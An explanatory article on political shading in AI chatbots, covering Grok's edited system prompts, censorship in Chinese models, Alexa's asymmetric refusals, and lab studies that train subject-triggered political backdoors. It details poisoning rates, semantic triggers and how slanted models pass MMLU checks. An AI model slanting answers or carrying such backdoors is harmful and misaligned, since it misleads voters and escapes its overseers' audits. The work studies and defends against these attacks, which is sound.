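# Topic-conditioned manipulation of AI answers on contested political subjects

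## What topic-conditioned shading is and where it can enter

Topic-conditioned shading, or "shading", is a slant in an AI chatbot's answers that appears only when a particular party, candidate or issue comes up. Slant is the degree to which an answer favours one political side through its claims, emphasis, sources, tone or refusals. A chatbot can treat nearly all candidates and issues fairly and still treat one politician worse than a rival, whether or not anyone intended it. People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to read up on candidates and ballot issues. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to continue a piece of writing from enormous amounts of text. Companies then train the models further to answer questions.

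In an invented race for mayor, Karen Lindqvist and Paul Dorsey have each served one term as the city's housing commissioner. Each approved about 3,000 homes against a target of 4,000, and the city auditor faulted both for slow permits. When a voter asks a chatbot about Lindqvist's record on housing, the answer opens with the 3,000 homes, quotes a tenants' group that admires her, and ends by noting that the total fell somewhat short of the target. When another voter asks the same question about Dorsey, the answer opens with the missed target, describes the auditor's findings, quotes a builder who lost a year waiting for a permit, and mentions the 3,000 homes only in a subordinate clause near the end.

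A fact-checker would pass both answers. The problem shows only when someone compares them and finds the same record described as an achievement in one and a failure in the other.

### The forms it takes

Omission is the most obvious form in the pair of answers. The auditor criticised both commissioners, but only Dorsey's answer mentions the criticism. Emphasis depends on how much space and detail a point gets, and order depends on where the point appears. "Dorsey missed his target but approved 3,000 homes" and "Dorsey approved 3,000 homes but missed his target" contain the same facts but leave different impressions. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 techniques of this general kind in seven categories. The techniques include burying a fact in the middle of a paragraph and presenting one side's most embarrassing supporters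 as typical of it.

The choice of sources can shade an answer just as much. The tenants' group and the builder both hold their opinions sincerely, but a chatbot that keeps citing an admirer of one candidate and a critic of the other has taken a side. Small word choices can also slant the tone, as when a chatbot writes that Lindqvist "noted" that building costs had risen but Dorsey "claimed" it, or states her successes flatly and adds "arguably" to his. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates such lopsided wording from the omission of one side's facts, and treats moral judgements that go beyond the evidence as a further kind of bias. Phan and colleagues add double standards of proof, where a chatbot demands evidence for claims that help one side and takes the other side's claims at face value.

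Refusal is different because it may leave no text to compare. Suppose each campaign asks for a leaflet, and the chatbot writes Lindqvist's but tells Dorsey's volunteer that it would rather not take part in politics. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which describes how OpenAI tests its own models, counts unjustified refusals as one of five forms of bias. Asymmetric coverage is another, and OpenAI points out that bias can appear "even when individual facts are correct". One-sided refusals violate even-handedness, which means giving opposing political requests the same depth, engagement and quality of answer.

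The chatbot can also make an outright recommendation by telling the voter to choose Lindqvist. This is the bluntest form of shading and the easiest to catch from a single answer. A rule against endorsements achieves less than one might hope, because a chatbot that never recommends anyone can still shade its answers in all the other ways.

Phan and colleagues describe each of their techniques as "individually defensible", and that seems right, since any writer has to choose what to begin with and what to leave out. Shading becomes apparent when these choices keep putting the same candidate at a disadvantage.

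### Lean, intent and real differences

A chatbot can express strong opinions or be harsh without being slanted. Phan and colleagues give the example of a person who says "I hate cats" but dislikes all animals equally, and so is not biased against cats. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that is equally scathing about every politician in a race favours none of them.

A chatbot's political slant can be broad or narrow. A general lean is a slant in the same direction across most political topics. For example, a chatbot might sound slightly more sympathetic to the left on taxes, policing, immigration and schools. Shading is a slant confined to a particular topic. A chatbot can have both, sometimes in opposite directions, as when one that leans mildly left is unfair to a particular left-wing candidate.

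A slant may be unintended. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), a study of how chatbots discuss scandals at the companies that built them, distinguishes three possible origins for a slant. The developer may have put it there deliberately, the developer's choices may have produced it as a side effect, or it may have emerged in the model as a goal at odds with society's interests. As an example of a side effect, if local newspapers wrote ten times as much about Dorsey's permit delays as about Lindqvist's, a model trained on those newspapers could well reproduce the imbalance. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, points to the politics of the websites that supply much of the training text, and suggests that companies recruit a wider mix of people to rate models' answers during training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model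 Spec* (2026), which explains how the company writes and applies its published rules for its models, acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that breaks those rules.

*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues that none of this is accidental, because companies in effect decide their models' politics when they choose the data, instructions and goals. This is hard to dispute for broad policy, but the argument is weaker for shading against one mayoral candidate, whom the developer has probably never heard of. The answers alone can't show whether the shading was deliberate, because an instruction to disparage Dorsey and one-sided press coverage can produce the same paragraph. Telling them apart requires the instructions, the training data or the company's records. "Shading" describes the answers whatever their cause, and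 "manipulation" is the right word only when the shading is deliberate.

It also matters whether the candidates are alike. Lindqvist and Dorsey have identical records by design. If a court had convicted Dorsey of taking bribes from a builder, a fair answer about him would include the conviction and would be less favorable than the answer about her. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), models should give viewpoints attention in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them, rather than equally. Phan and colleagues go further and list false balance, presenting a fringe view as the equal of a consensus, as a manipulation technique. Unequal answers are therefore evidence of slant only to the extent that the two subjects deserve equal ones, and people will disagree about that when the politicians are real.

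*Poli-Bias* (2026), which compares how models handle mirrored questions about countries in conflict, notes that some unequal pairs arise because the model rejects the premise of one version. It may treat the described action as implausible for that country and decline to analyse the scenario. This is not a preference for one side and needs a different remedy, but the person who asked still gets a different analysis from someone who asked about the other country.

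### One question, five stages

The question about Dorsey's housing record passes through several layers before an answer comes back, and shading can enter at any of them.

The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Developers first train a model on a vast body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Someone who wants shading in the weights needs a backdoor, which is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. In the simplest kind of backdoor, the trigger is a fixed phrase that only the attacker knows. Political shading needs a semantic trigger, which is a subject or meaning, such as any question about the politician Dorsey. Voters then set it off by asking about Dorsey in their own words. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report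 on covert tampering with AI systems, regards corrupted training data as the main route for such tampering and lists hostile states and insiders among those who might try it.

The next place shading can enter is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company running a chatbot adds before the user's message, usually unseen by the user. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, posts the text it adds to every conversation in its web and mobile apps on a public page, *System Prompts*. Updates to that text do not apply to the API, the interface through which developers query a model directly, often without the consumer app's instructions and memory. The published text is also incomplete. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that Claude could describe the rules for a tool that its published prompt no longer mentioned. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce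 song lyrics*, Willison (2026) accepts Claude's explanation that separate blocks of instructions cover memory, web search and other features, and that Anthropic does not post those blocks with the rest.

Because a system prompt is text, anyone with access can change it in minutes without retraining the model. One line can single out a person, as when xAI gave its chatbot Grok an instruction about sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Businesses that build products on another company's model also write instructions. In its rules, OpenAI ranks its own instructions first, the business customer's second and the user's third. In one example from those rules, a customer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model is supposed to comply, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the change. OpenAI has promised never to use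 system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT. It encourages its business customers to follow the same principle but does not require them to.

Personalization is a chatbot's use of a user's earlier conversations or account details when it answers. Metaxa and Engler mention names, jobs, locations, stated preferences and personal files among the things chatbots now store. If the voter complained about Dorsey last month, the answer may be harsher than the one a neighbour would get. This can happen without anyone planning it, through sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to the views it infers the user holds. OpenAI's rules forbid personalization from overriding the default of objectivity, except for legal compliance.

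For a current race, the chatbot will probably search the web and use the pages it finds to write its answer. This step, called retrieval, lets people with no access to the system influence the answer, since anyone can publish a page about Dorsey. OpenAI instructs its models to ignore commands in web pages, which offers some protection against a page that orders the chatbot to attack Dorsey but none against a page that is merely one-sided, because the chatbot searches in order to use what pages contain. The operator can also shade answers by restricting which sites the chatbot uses. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, runs on technology from the search company Perplexity, and as far as Brookings could tell, Truth Social had mainly adjusted the list of outlets the chatbot cites.

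The output filter comes last. This software checks the draft answer before the user sees it and can replace it with a refusal. Similar filters check the user's question before it reaches the model. Metaxa and Engler point out that two services can advertise the same model and behave differently because their filters differ. They also note that Google restricted what Gemini would answer about the 2024 elections in the United States and India. A restriction on elections in general is a policy that voters can argue about, but a filter that blocks questions about Dorsey and allows those about Lindqvist is shading, even if the model itself is fair.

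| Stage | Who normally sets it | Who else could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer | An employee with access to training; a business customer that fine-tunes its own version; a publisher or a state that plants text where developers collect data |
| System prompt | The developer, and the business customer for its own product | An employee who edits the text without approval |
| Personalization | The developer, or a business customer that adds its own user records | An employee who changes how the system uses those records |
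| Retrieval | The developer or business customer, through the search engine and the permitted sites | An outside publisher who writes pages for chatbots to find |
| Output filter | The developer or business customer | An employee who alters the list of blocked subjects |

Governments have no row of their own because they can pressure whoever controls each stage. They can pass laws about what a chatbot may state or attach conditions to what they buy. Brookings describes a Trump administration executive order that limits federal agencies to models showing "ideological neutrality" and counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological. This gives a company that wants a federal contract a reason to adjust its model's answers on those subjects, even if no official changes the model.

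### Why a narrow slant is harder to notice

Almost any set of political questions will detect a general lean, because it affects answers on nearly every topic, but shading can be detected only with questions on the affected topic. OpenAI's test of political bias has about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. If a model were unfair on one of those topics and fair on the other 99, the average score would move by only a hundredth of the shift on that topic, and the model would look fair. The test would entirely miss shading about a candidate for mayor, because it would include no questions about that candidate.

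Banerjee and Aarne draw a similar contrast from a security perspective. They consider systematic political bias the least worrying kind of tampering because standard evaluations catch it fairly easily, whereas a backdoor can lie dormant until its trigger appears. Political triggers are easier to find than a secret passphrase, because the names on a ballot are public and an auditor can try every one. In practice, that requires funding for tests that cover thousands of local races, often in several languages.

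Individual users are less able to detect shading, since a voter who asks about Dorsey has little reason to ask the same question about Lindqvist in the same words. Even a voter who did could not conclude much from one pair of answers, because a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Finke and Casper point out that slants of this kind are invisible in normal use and that finding them takes fairly large statistical tests. The usual test is the paired-query audit, which sends two requests that differ only in the political side named or favoured and compares the answers. A grader, which can be a person or a model, scores the answers. The measure of shading is the gap between the two sides' scores, averaged over many pairs.

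Companies can change a system prompt or a filter without announcing it, and Metaxa and Engler stress that researchers cannot go back and ask what a chatbot would have answered last week. Shading that lasted for the ten days before an election might leave no trace beyond the conversations themselves.

Most outside investigators can run only a black-box audit, a test in which they see a system's inputs and outputs but not its weights, instructions or training data. Such an audit can establish that Dorsey gets worse answers than Lindqvist, but it usually will not reveal which of the five stages is responsible. If the auditor works through the API, the test may also leave out the system prompt and personalization that real voters encounter.

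## Documented cases of answers changed on particular political topics

Outsiders have occasionally traced the slant in a chatbot's answers to a particular stage. The best-known cases involve Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly when people tag it in posts on Musk's social network X. X users regularly asked Grok to settle their arguments, so many people saw changes in its answers.

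### Grok in February 2025

In early 2025, Grok drew news coverage for naming Elon Musk and Donald Trump among the leading sources of misinformation on X. In February, a line was added to its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok could still search for the subject but was supposed to disregard the critical results. VentureBeat traced the discovery to Wyatt Walls, an X user who posts about AI and law and published screenshots of the instruction.

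Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed an employee who had edited the prompt without asking anyone, and that he said this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the line after users complained. Users were able to find it because xAI let them read Grok's system prompt.

Removing the line may not have undone the change. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer afterwards, and in tests that April it no longer repeated its criticism of the two men, although xAI said it had not changed the prompt again. The Decoder suspects further training or some adjustment of the model's output. A routine model update or different search results could also have had the same effect, and outsiders had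 no way to check. Babuschkin answered "Good point" to a call for xAI to be more open about such controls.

### Grok in May 2025

On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated posts. One person had asked about a baseball player's salary, another had asked how often HBO had changed its name, and a third had posted a picture of a dog. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document the replies, and CNBC then reproduced them, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recounts. The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted.

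xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it posted an explanation. At about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which violated the company's policies and values. xAI didn't name the person or disclose the wording.

The only circulating version of the wording came from Grok itself, in a reply to the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warns against relying on it, because chatbots make things up, including things about themselves. Still, two computer scientists who spoke to the news site 404 Media had also pointed to the system prompt, since someone who wanted to change a bot's answers very fast, with no regard for side effects, would edit it. Grok's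 replies alone could not have shown whether the system prompt was the cause, because a similar fixation can be produced in another way. In 2024 Anthropic had openly made a version of Claude fixate on the Golden Gate Bridge by finding the parts of the model that represent the bridge and amplifying them.

On May 15 Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust and suggested that someone might have manipulated the number for political reasons. According to The Decoder, this could be a by-product of the same edit, because the wording Grok gave Tufekci included a general instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives." By May 21 Grok was using mainstream academic sources on both subjects.

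People noticed the May change because it made Grok write about murdered farmers in reply to unrelated questions, such as one about baseball. Grok wrote to one user that the claim of white genocide "is highly debated", and that some people argue white farmers face disproportionate violence. Had the edit affected only questions about South Africa, such a reply would have passed for balance. To recognise it as slanted, a user would have had to know what Grok wrote about the same claim a day earlier. The subject was also current in American politics, because the Trump administration had granted refugee status to dozens of white South Africans that week.

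The February edit did stay on topic, so it gives some idea of what would have happened. Users caught it, but they could compare Grok's answers with its earlier ones about Musk and Trump, which had been in the news, and they could read the offending instruction. They would have had neither advantage with an on-topic edit about a less famous person in a chatbot with a hidden prompt.

xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and VentureBeat quotes its promise that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review, since whoever made the May edit had got around the existing review. And it would staff a team around the clock to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

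These measures suit the problem xAI described, a lone employee acting without permission, but they do much less about a change the company wants. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI itself altered Grok's instructions in July 2025 to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and that users accused the bot of a renewed tilt to the right. The instruction covered every subject, so its likely effect is a general lean rather than shading on particular topics. A review process would not have stopped it. Publishing the instructions at least lets people argue about such a line, provided that the bot runs on the published text.

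### Chinese models and the law behind them

In China, the state pressures AI companies to treat some subjects differently. Rules issued in 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies whose services can sway public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch, and the internet regulator audits how their models answer politically sensitive questions. By November 2025, according to the think tank CEIAS, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered. During an enforcement campaign that year, the regulator reported that one company had tightened its selection of training data and that others had improved their blocking of sensitive content.

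Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in 2026, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while the five American models refused between 0% and 3%. The gap was much smaller on the 30 questions about Chinese subjects that the government lets people discuss, which counts against the idea that the Chinese models are simply weaker or more cautious overall. Pan and Xu add that this comparison can't prove that Chinese law caused the difference. ChatGLM, which refused the least of the four Chinese models, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, which may suggest that the rules mattered, but its academic origins might also explain its openness.

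In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country. The versions differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The table gives the share of English-language requests that the models refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented country |
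|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

In one pair of prompts, the Chinese model Kimi offered a practical framework for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the prompt used Chinese city names, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

The American models also refused more often when the request was about China, perhaps because they treat organising there as risky for the user. A gap between China and elsewhere is not by itself a sign of state censorship, so the argument for censorship rests mostly on the gap being larger in the Chinese models (about 62 points, against 23 in the American models).

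Averaged over the three settings, the Chinese models refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government but only 42% of requests to criticise it without organising anyone, so the refusals did more than protect the government from criticism. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors were more concerned with collective action than with complaint. An auditor who looked only for pro-government and anti-government answers would miss much of this pattern.

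### Answers that leave things out

A model can answer a question and still leave out the substance. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tested R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the two can be compared. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had suppressed articles. Twelve produced an error message or nothing. On another 72, about 11%, the reasoning used words from the topic but the answer used none of them. Words such as "transparency", "oversight" and "government" also tended to be missing from R1's answers, compared with those another DeepSeek model wrote from the same reasoning.

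None of the 20 neutral control topics showed either problem, but 20 is a small sample. If R1 dropped the subject 11% of the time on every topic, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing no cases among the 20 controls. The controls also covered events such as the Maui wildfires and the death of Queen Elizabeth II, so sensitivity isn't the only way they differ from the sensitive topics. The stronger evidence is that answers on the control topics kept significantly more of the topic's words overall.

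Some answers replace the missing facts with false ones. Pan and Xu report that a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers to about 22% of their questions, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. Some of these inaccuracies may be ordinary errors, since a model trained on little text about a dissident will sometimes produce a false biography.

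In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) matched questions about Chinese events with questions built the same way about Western ones, for example pairing the Tiananmen Square killings with the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University. Over three generations of one model family, refusals fell from 25% to zero, which would look like an improvement on a test that counted only refusals, but the answers moved to the top of a five-point scale that measured how much they repeated the Communist Party's account. These scores should be treated with some caution because they come from a single AI grader, and on a related task AI graders found political evasion two to three times as often as people did. A first screen with eight prompts per condition also suggested that many models treated Chinese subjects differently, but most of those differences vanished with 32 prompts.

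### What changes with the language

How much a model shades its answers can also depend on the language of the question. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the Chinese model agreed with Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English, so a reviewer who tested it only in English would have found it fairly open.

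In the experiment with swapped place names, the gap between China and foreign countries was about 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English. Part of this difference reflects how the models declined rather than greater openness. In Chinese, the models deflected in 23% of their political answers, for example by recommending official channels or heavily qualifying the help they gave, compared with 2% in English. When Liu and colleagues counted deflections as unhelpful, the Chinese-language gap grew but remained smaller than the English one.

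If a model answers differently in two languages, that doesn't show that anyone instructed it to. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Neither company is under the authority of Chinese regulators. Chinese government positions appear in text that developers everywhere use for training, and decades of censorship have removed much of the text that would contradict those positions. Pan and Xu found that all the models they tested refused more often in Chinese, but language made far less difference than whether the model came from China.

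Refusals can also reflect missing information rather than manipulation. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, and that two Russian models refused very often in Russian. However, some of the apparent refusals were replies that the model had no information about the person.

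### Weights or filter

A filter applies only to the company's own service, but behaviour trained into a model's weights remains when someone downloads them. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, all publish weights, so researchers can compare a downloaded copy with the company's service.

Filters leave fairly recognisable traces. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that software on DeepSeek's servers interrupts or overwrites its app's answers on subjects such as Tiananmen. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested questions about Taiwan, found that both the model and a filter affected Qwen3 Max's answers. The model answered some questions by claiming that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China", while others, including "Is Taiwan a country?", returned only a server error.

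Such filters can be crude. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested eight models from Chinese providers on questions about company reports and recorded 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts. Filtering blocked questions about the finances of Ralph Lauren, the clothing company, because it had mentioned business disruptions from protests in Hong Kong. Refusals depended on the access route as well as the model, because an intermediary that hosts a model may not run the developer's filter. A test through one route therefore can't show that the model's answers are unfiltered on another.

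Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, tested R1 outside DeepSeek's own service to isolate the effect of the model's weights. They discarded any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe or harmful, since refusals of those would reveal little about Chinese politics. This left roughly 10,030 English prompts that R1 would not answer properly. In 97% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China, and in 3% it openly refused. R1 behaves this way even when people run it on their own machines, so DeepSeek's app filter can't be the whole cause.

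Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, reported a result that seems to conflict with this. They asked eight systems 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and measured how much each system's answers differed from the others'. R1 on DeepSeek's own service stood out, but the copy of R1 that Amazon hosts did not. The two copies behaved alike on American subjects.

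These results can be reconciled. Naseh and colleagues kept prompts because R1 censored them, so their collection proves that the weights contain the behaviour but does not show how common it is. Arbabi and Kerschbaum averaged over a broad set of questions, so a few stock answers might not have changed the score noticeably. Most likely, the weights carry some of the censorship and DeepSeek's service adds more. Liu and colleagues, who worked mostly through the companies' services, state that they cannot separate the effects of the weights from those of the service in their own results.

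It is less clear whether the censorship persists when other companies build on these models. *Guided Intelligence*, by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers working from Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. But Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes an experiment in which the San Francisco company CTGT trained a separate model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT tested both models on 152 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair about China and the other not. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that there was. CTGT tried this with only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. It had built the new model for financial work, so the training may have included little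 about Chinese politics.

### Alexa and the 2024 election

Even a glaring asymmetry in answers can come from an oversight. In early September 2024, videos with millions of views showed Amazon's voice assistant Alexa declining to give reasons to vote for Donald Trump and then offering several for Kamala Harris. Reporters got the same result, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers when asked why to vote*. In one test Alexa praised Harris as "a female of color with a comprehensive plan to address racial injustice", and in another as a former prosecutor who was tough on crime. Senator Lindsey Graham wrote in a letter, publicised on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website, that many conservatives saw the exchange as "exhibit A" of technology companies' bias towards liberal causes.

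Amazon told the press that Alexa's different answers about Harris and Trump were "an error that was quickly fixed", according to KENS 5's *Yes, Amazon Alexa gave reasons to vote for Harris but not Trump*. Amazon gave House Judiciary Committee staff a fuller explanation, which a source familiar with the briefing described in Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed*. Amazon had written fixed refusals for questions about why to vote for Trump or Joe Biden, but not for Harris, because few people asked about her. She entered the race on July 21, when Biden withdrew. Between that day and September 2, Alexa received 14,000 requests for reasons to vote for Trump and 225 for Harris. Amazon added the missing refusal within two hours of the video appearing, apologised at the briefing, and later extended the refusals to all candidates.

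This is Amazon's account at second hand, but it fits the facts better than a plan to help Harris does. Alexa also had a fixed refusal for Biden, and a list of candidates drawn up before July would have produced this result. The effect on voters was the same either way. For six weeks, a filter meant to keep Alexa out of politics stopped it from answering questions about Trump while letting it recommend Harris.

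### How much the known cases can show

The known cases show that shading happens in products people use, and that an edited prompt, a model's training and an incomplete filter have each caused it. They are a poor guide to how often it happens, because each case had to be noticed first. People noticed because they could read the prompt, the replies were absurd, the weights could be downloaded, or two answers made for an effective comparison in a video. Mild shading that stays on its subject, in a closed model with an unpublished prompt, gives people none of these ways to notice it, so it would be missing from the record whether it was rare or common.

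The same bias affects which methods of manipulation look important. Prompts dominate the news about Grok because they leak and companies can restore them within hours. None of these cases depended on personalization, but that may be only because it is hard to catch a chatbot treating one user's candidate unfairly when no one else sees the conversation.

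## Laboratory experiments that train a slant on one subject into a model

Users traced Grok's February 2025 edit because anyone could read the text of the instruction. A slant trained into a model's weights leaves no instruction to read, so it is harder to trace. In laboratory experiments, though, the researchers train the slant in themselves, so they know it is there and can compare the model with a copy that did not get that training.

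### How training ties a slant to a subject

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights using example questions and answers, so that the model becomes more likely to produce similar answers. If most of the examples are ordinary but the few about Paul Dorsey are all disapproving, the model can fit both groups only by treating Dorsey differently from everyone else. Because a language model's answers depend on a question's subject as well as its wording, the disapproval spreads to questions about Dorsey that were not among the examples. The ordinary examples keep its other answers roughly unchanged.

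Most research on backdoors has used code words as triggers, which suit an attacker who wants to unlock forbidden behaviour for private use. An attacker who wants to sway voters needs a semantic trigger, which responds to the meaning of a question, because voters don't know the code word. Neither the voters nor anyone reading the conversation afterwards would find anything odd in the question.

*Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) warned of "propaganda-as-a-service". Later studies build on Virtual Prompt Injection, a method from *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023). A model trained this way answers questions on a chosen subject as if each included a hidden instruction, for example to describe Joe Biden negatively. It is meant to answer normally on other subjects.

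Yan and colleagues tried this on Alpaca, a small model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. They chose three subjects (Biden, OpenAI and abortion), wrote 200 test questions on each with ChatGPT's help, and had ChatGPT classify the answers as positive, neutral or negative. When they replaced 52 of the examples, or 0.1%, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 40%. With 520 replaced, it was 44.5%. The share of negative answers rose from 6% to 72% for OpenAI and from 10% to 32% for abortion.

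After the training, the model's answers to general requests scored 5.0 out of 10 for quality, against 5.1 before, and its answers on comparison subjects changed little. The quality score for answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3, so the AI grader detected a problem with them. The researchers read the answers themselves and found the bias hard to identify without looking things up.

The training worked better than an explicit instruction. When the researchers told the unmodified Alpaca to be subtly negative about Biden, only 11% of its answers were, because it was poor at following instructions. A more capable OpenAI model reached 44% with the same instruction. Yan and colleagues point out that a developer who wanted to steer public opinion might still prefer training to a written instruction, since prompts leak and other people can review logs. The Grok episode two years later supported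 their point.

They also suggest why OpenAI was the easiest subject to slant and abortion the hardest. The model's original training data contained far more writing about abortion than about OpenAI, a fairly recent company, so the new examples had less to override when the subject was OpenAI. If that is right, a model's answers about a candidate for mayor would be easier to slant than its answers about a president. Three subjects are too few to establish this, though.

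### Criticism was easier to train than praise

Yan and colleagues mainly considered an outsider who slips examples into someone else's training data and must keep them few to avoid notice. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) consider an adversary who builds the model. A builder doesn't need to hide the examples, so they can make up any share of the training data. This is realistic because anyone can fine-tune an open model and offer it on a site such as Hugging Face, where others download it knowing little about how it was made.

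The study reports more than 1,000 evaluations, most of them on Llama-2-7b, a small model that Meta released in 2023. Slanted examples made up between 5% and 100% of the fine-tuning data, and the subjects were again Biden, OpenAI and abortion. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, graded how negative each answer was, and the researchers rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.13 before fine-tuning.

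Virtual Prompt Injection had the largest effect, averaging 0.37 or 0.48 depending on how the researchers had prepared the training answers. Two other subject-triggered methods, plain fine-tuning and preference training (which teaches a model to favour one of two answers), averaged between 0.21 and 0.29. Two methods that relied on code words averaged between 0.17 and 0.22. Das and colleagues conclude that subjects generally make better triggers than code words for negative slant, but plain fine-tuning did no better on average than the code-word methods. The researchers also suspect that Virtual Prompt Injection led because its training answers came from GPT-4, while the other methods used Llama's own.

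Das and colleagues tested whether the models had lost ability by giving them MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The unmodified model scored 0.46. Nearly all the slanted models scored within 0.05 of that, and those trained with Virtual Prompt Injection matched it. The exception was models given a negative slant through one version of preference training, which averaged 0.36. Someone choosing a model by its MMLU score would usually not have detected the slant.

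Positive slant was harder to train. The best result on any subject was 0.10, a drop of 0.03 from the baseline, and preference training for praise often left the model slightly more negative. Yan and colleagues had earlier seen a milder version of this, which they attributed to the model's answers about Biden and OpenAI already being positive.

Das and colleagues add a second explanation, based on how likely the model was to write the training answers itself. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step. The higher the perplexity, the less likely the model is to write the text. For Biden, the praise had a perplexity of 7.24 and the criticism 5.39. The gap was similar for OpenAI (7.53 against 6.03) and smaller for abortion (6.07 against 5.59). Fine-tuning has to change the weights more to make unlikely text likely. A limited amount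 of it will therefore have more effect with criticism than with praise, and much more of it would risk damaging the model's other abilities.

The measurement probably explains part of the difference. The scale runs from no negativity to extreme negativity, so a neutral answer and an adoring one can both score close to zero. A model that starts at 0.13 has almost no room to show an improvement. In the 2023 experiment, where the grader could mark answers as positive, positive answers about abortion rose from 35.5% to 73%, and those about Biden from 82.5% to 93%. It seems safer to conclude that praise is hard to train, or at least to detect, when a model already speaks well of the subject. This matters for elections because favouring Lindqvist harms Dorsey in much the same way as criticising him.

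### Attempts to remove the slant

Das and colleagues tested two defences designed for someone who downloads a suspect model and wants to remove a slant without knowing which subject the slant concerns.

CROW (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) is a method for removing a backdoor from a model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a revised internal representation to the next. Min and colleagues observed that these representations change smoothly from layer to layer in a clean model, while a trigger in a backdoored model causes abrupt jumps. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model on 100 clean examples. At each step it disturbs the input slightly, in whatever direction makes the representations in neighbouring layers differ most, and then adjusts the weights to reduce both the usual error in predicting the text and a penalty for those differences. This should stop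 the trigger from disrupting the later layers.

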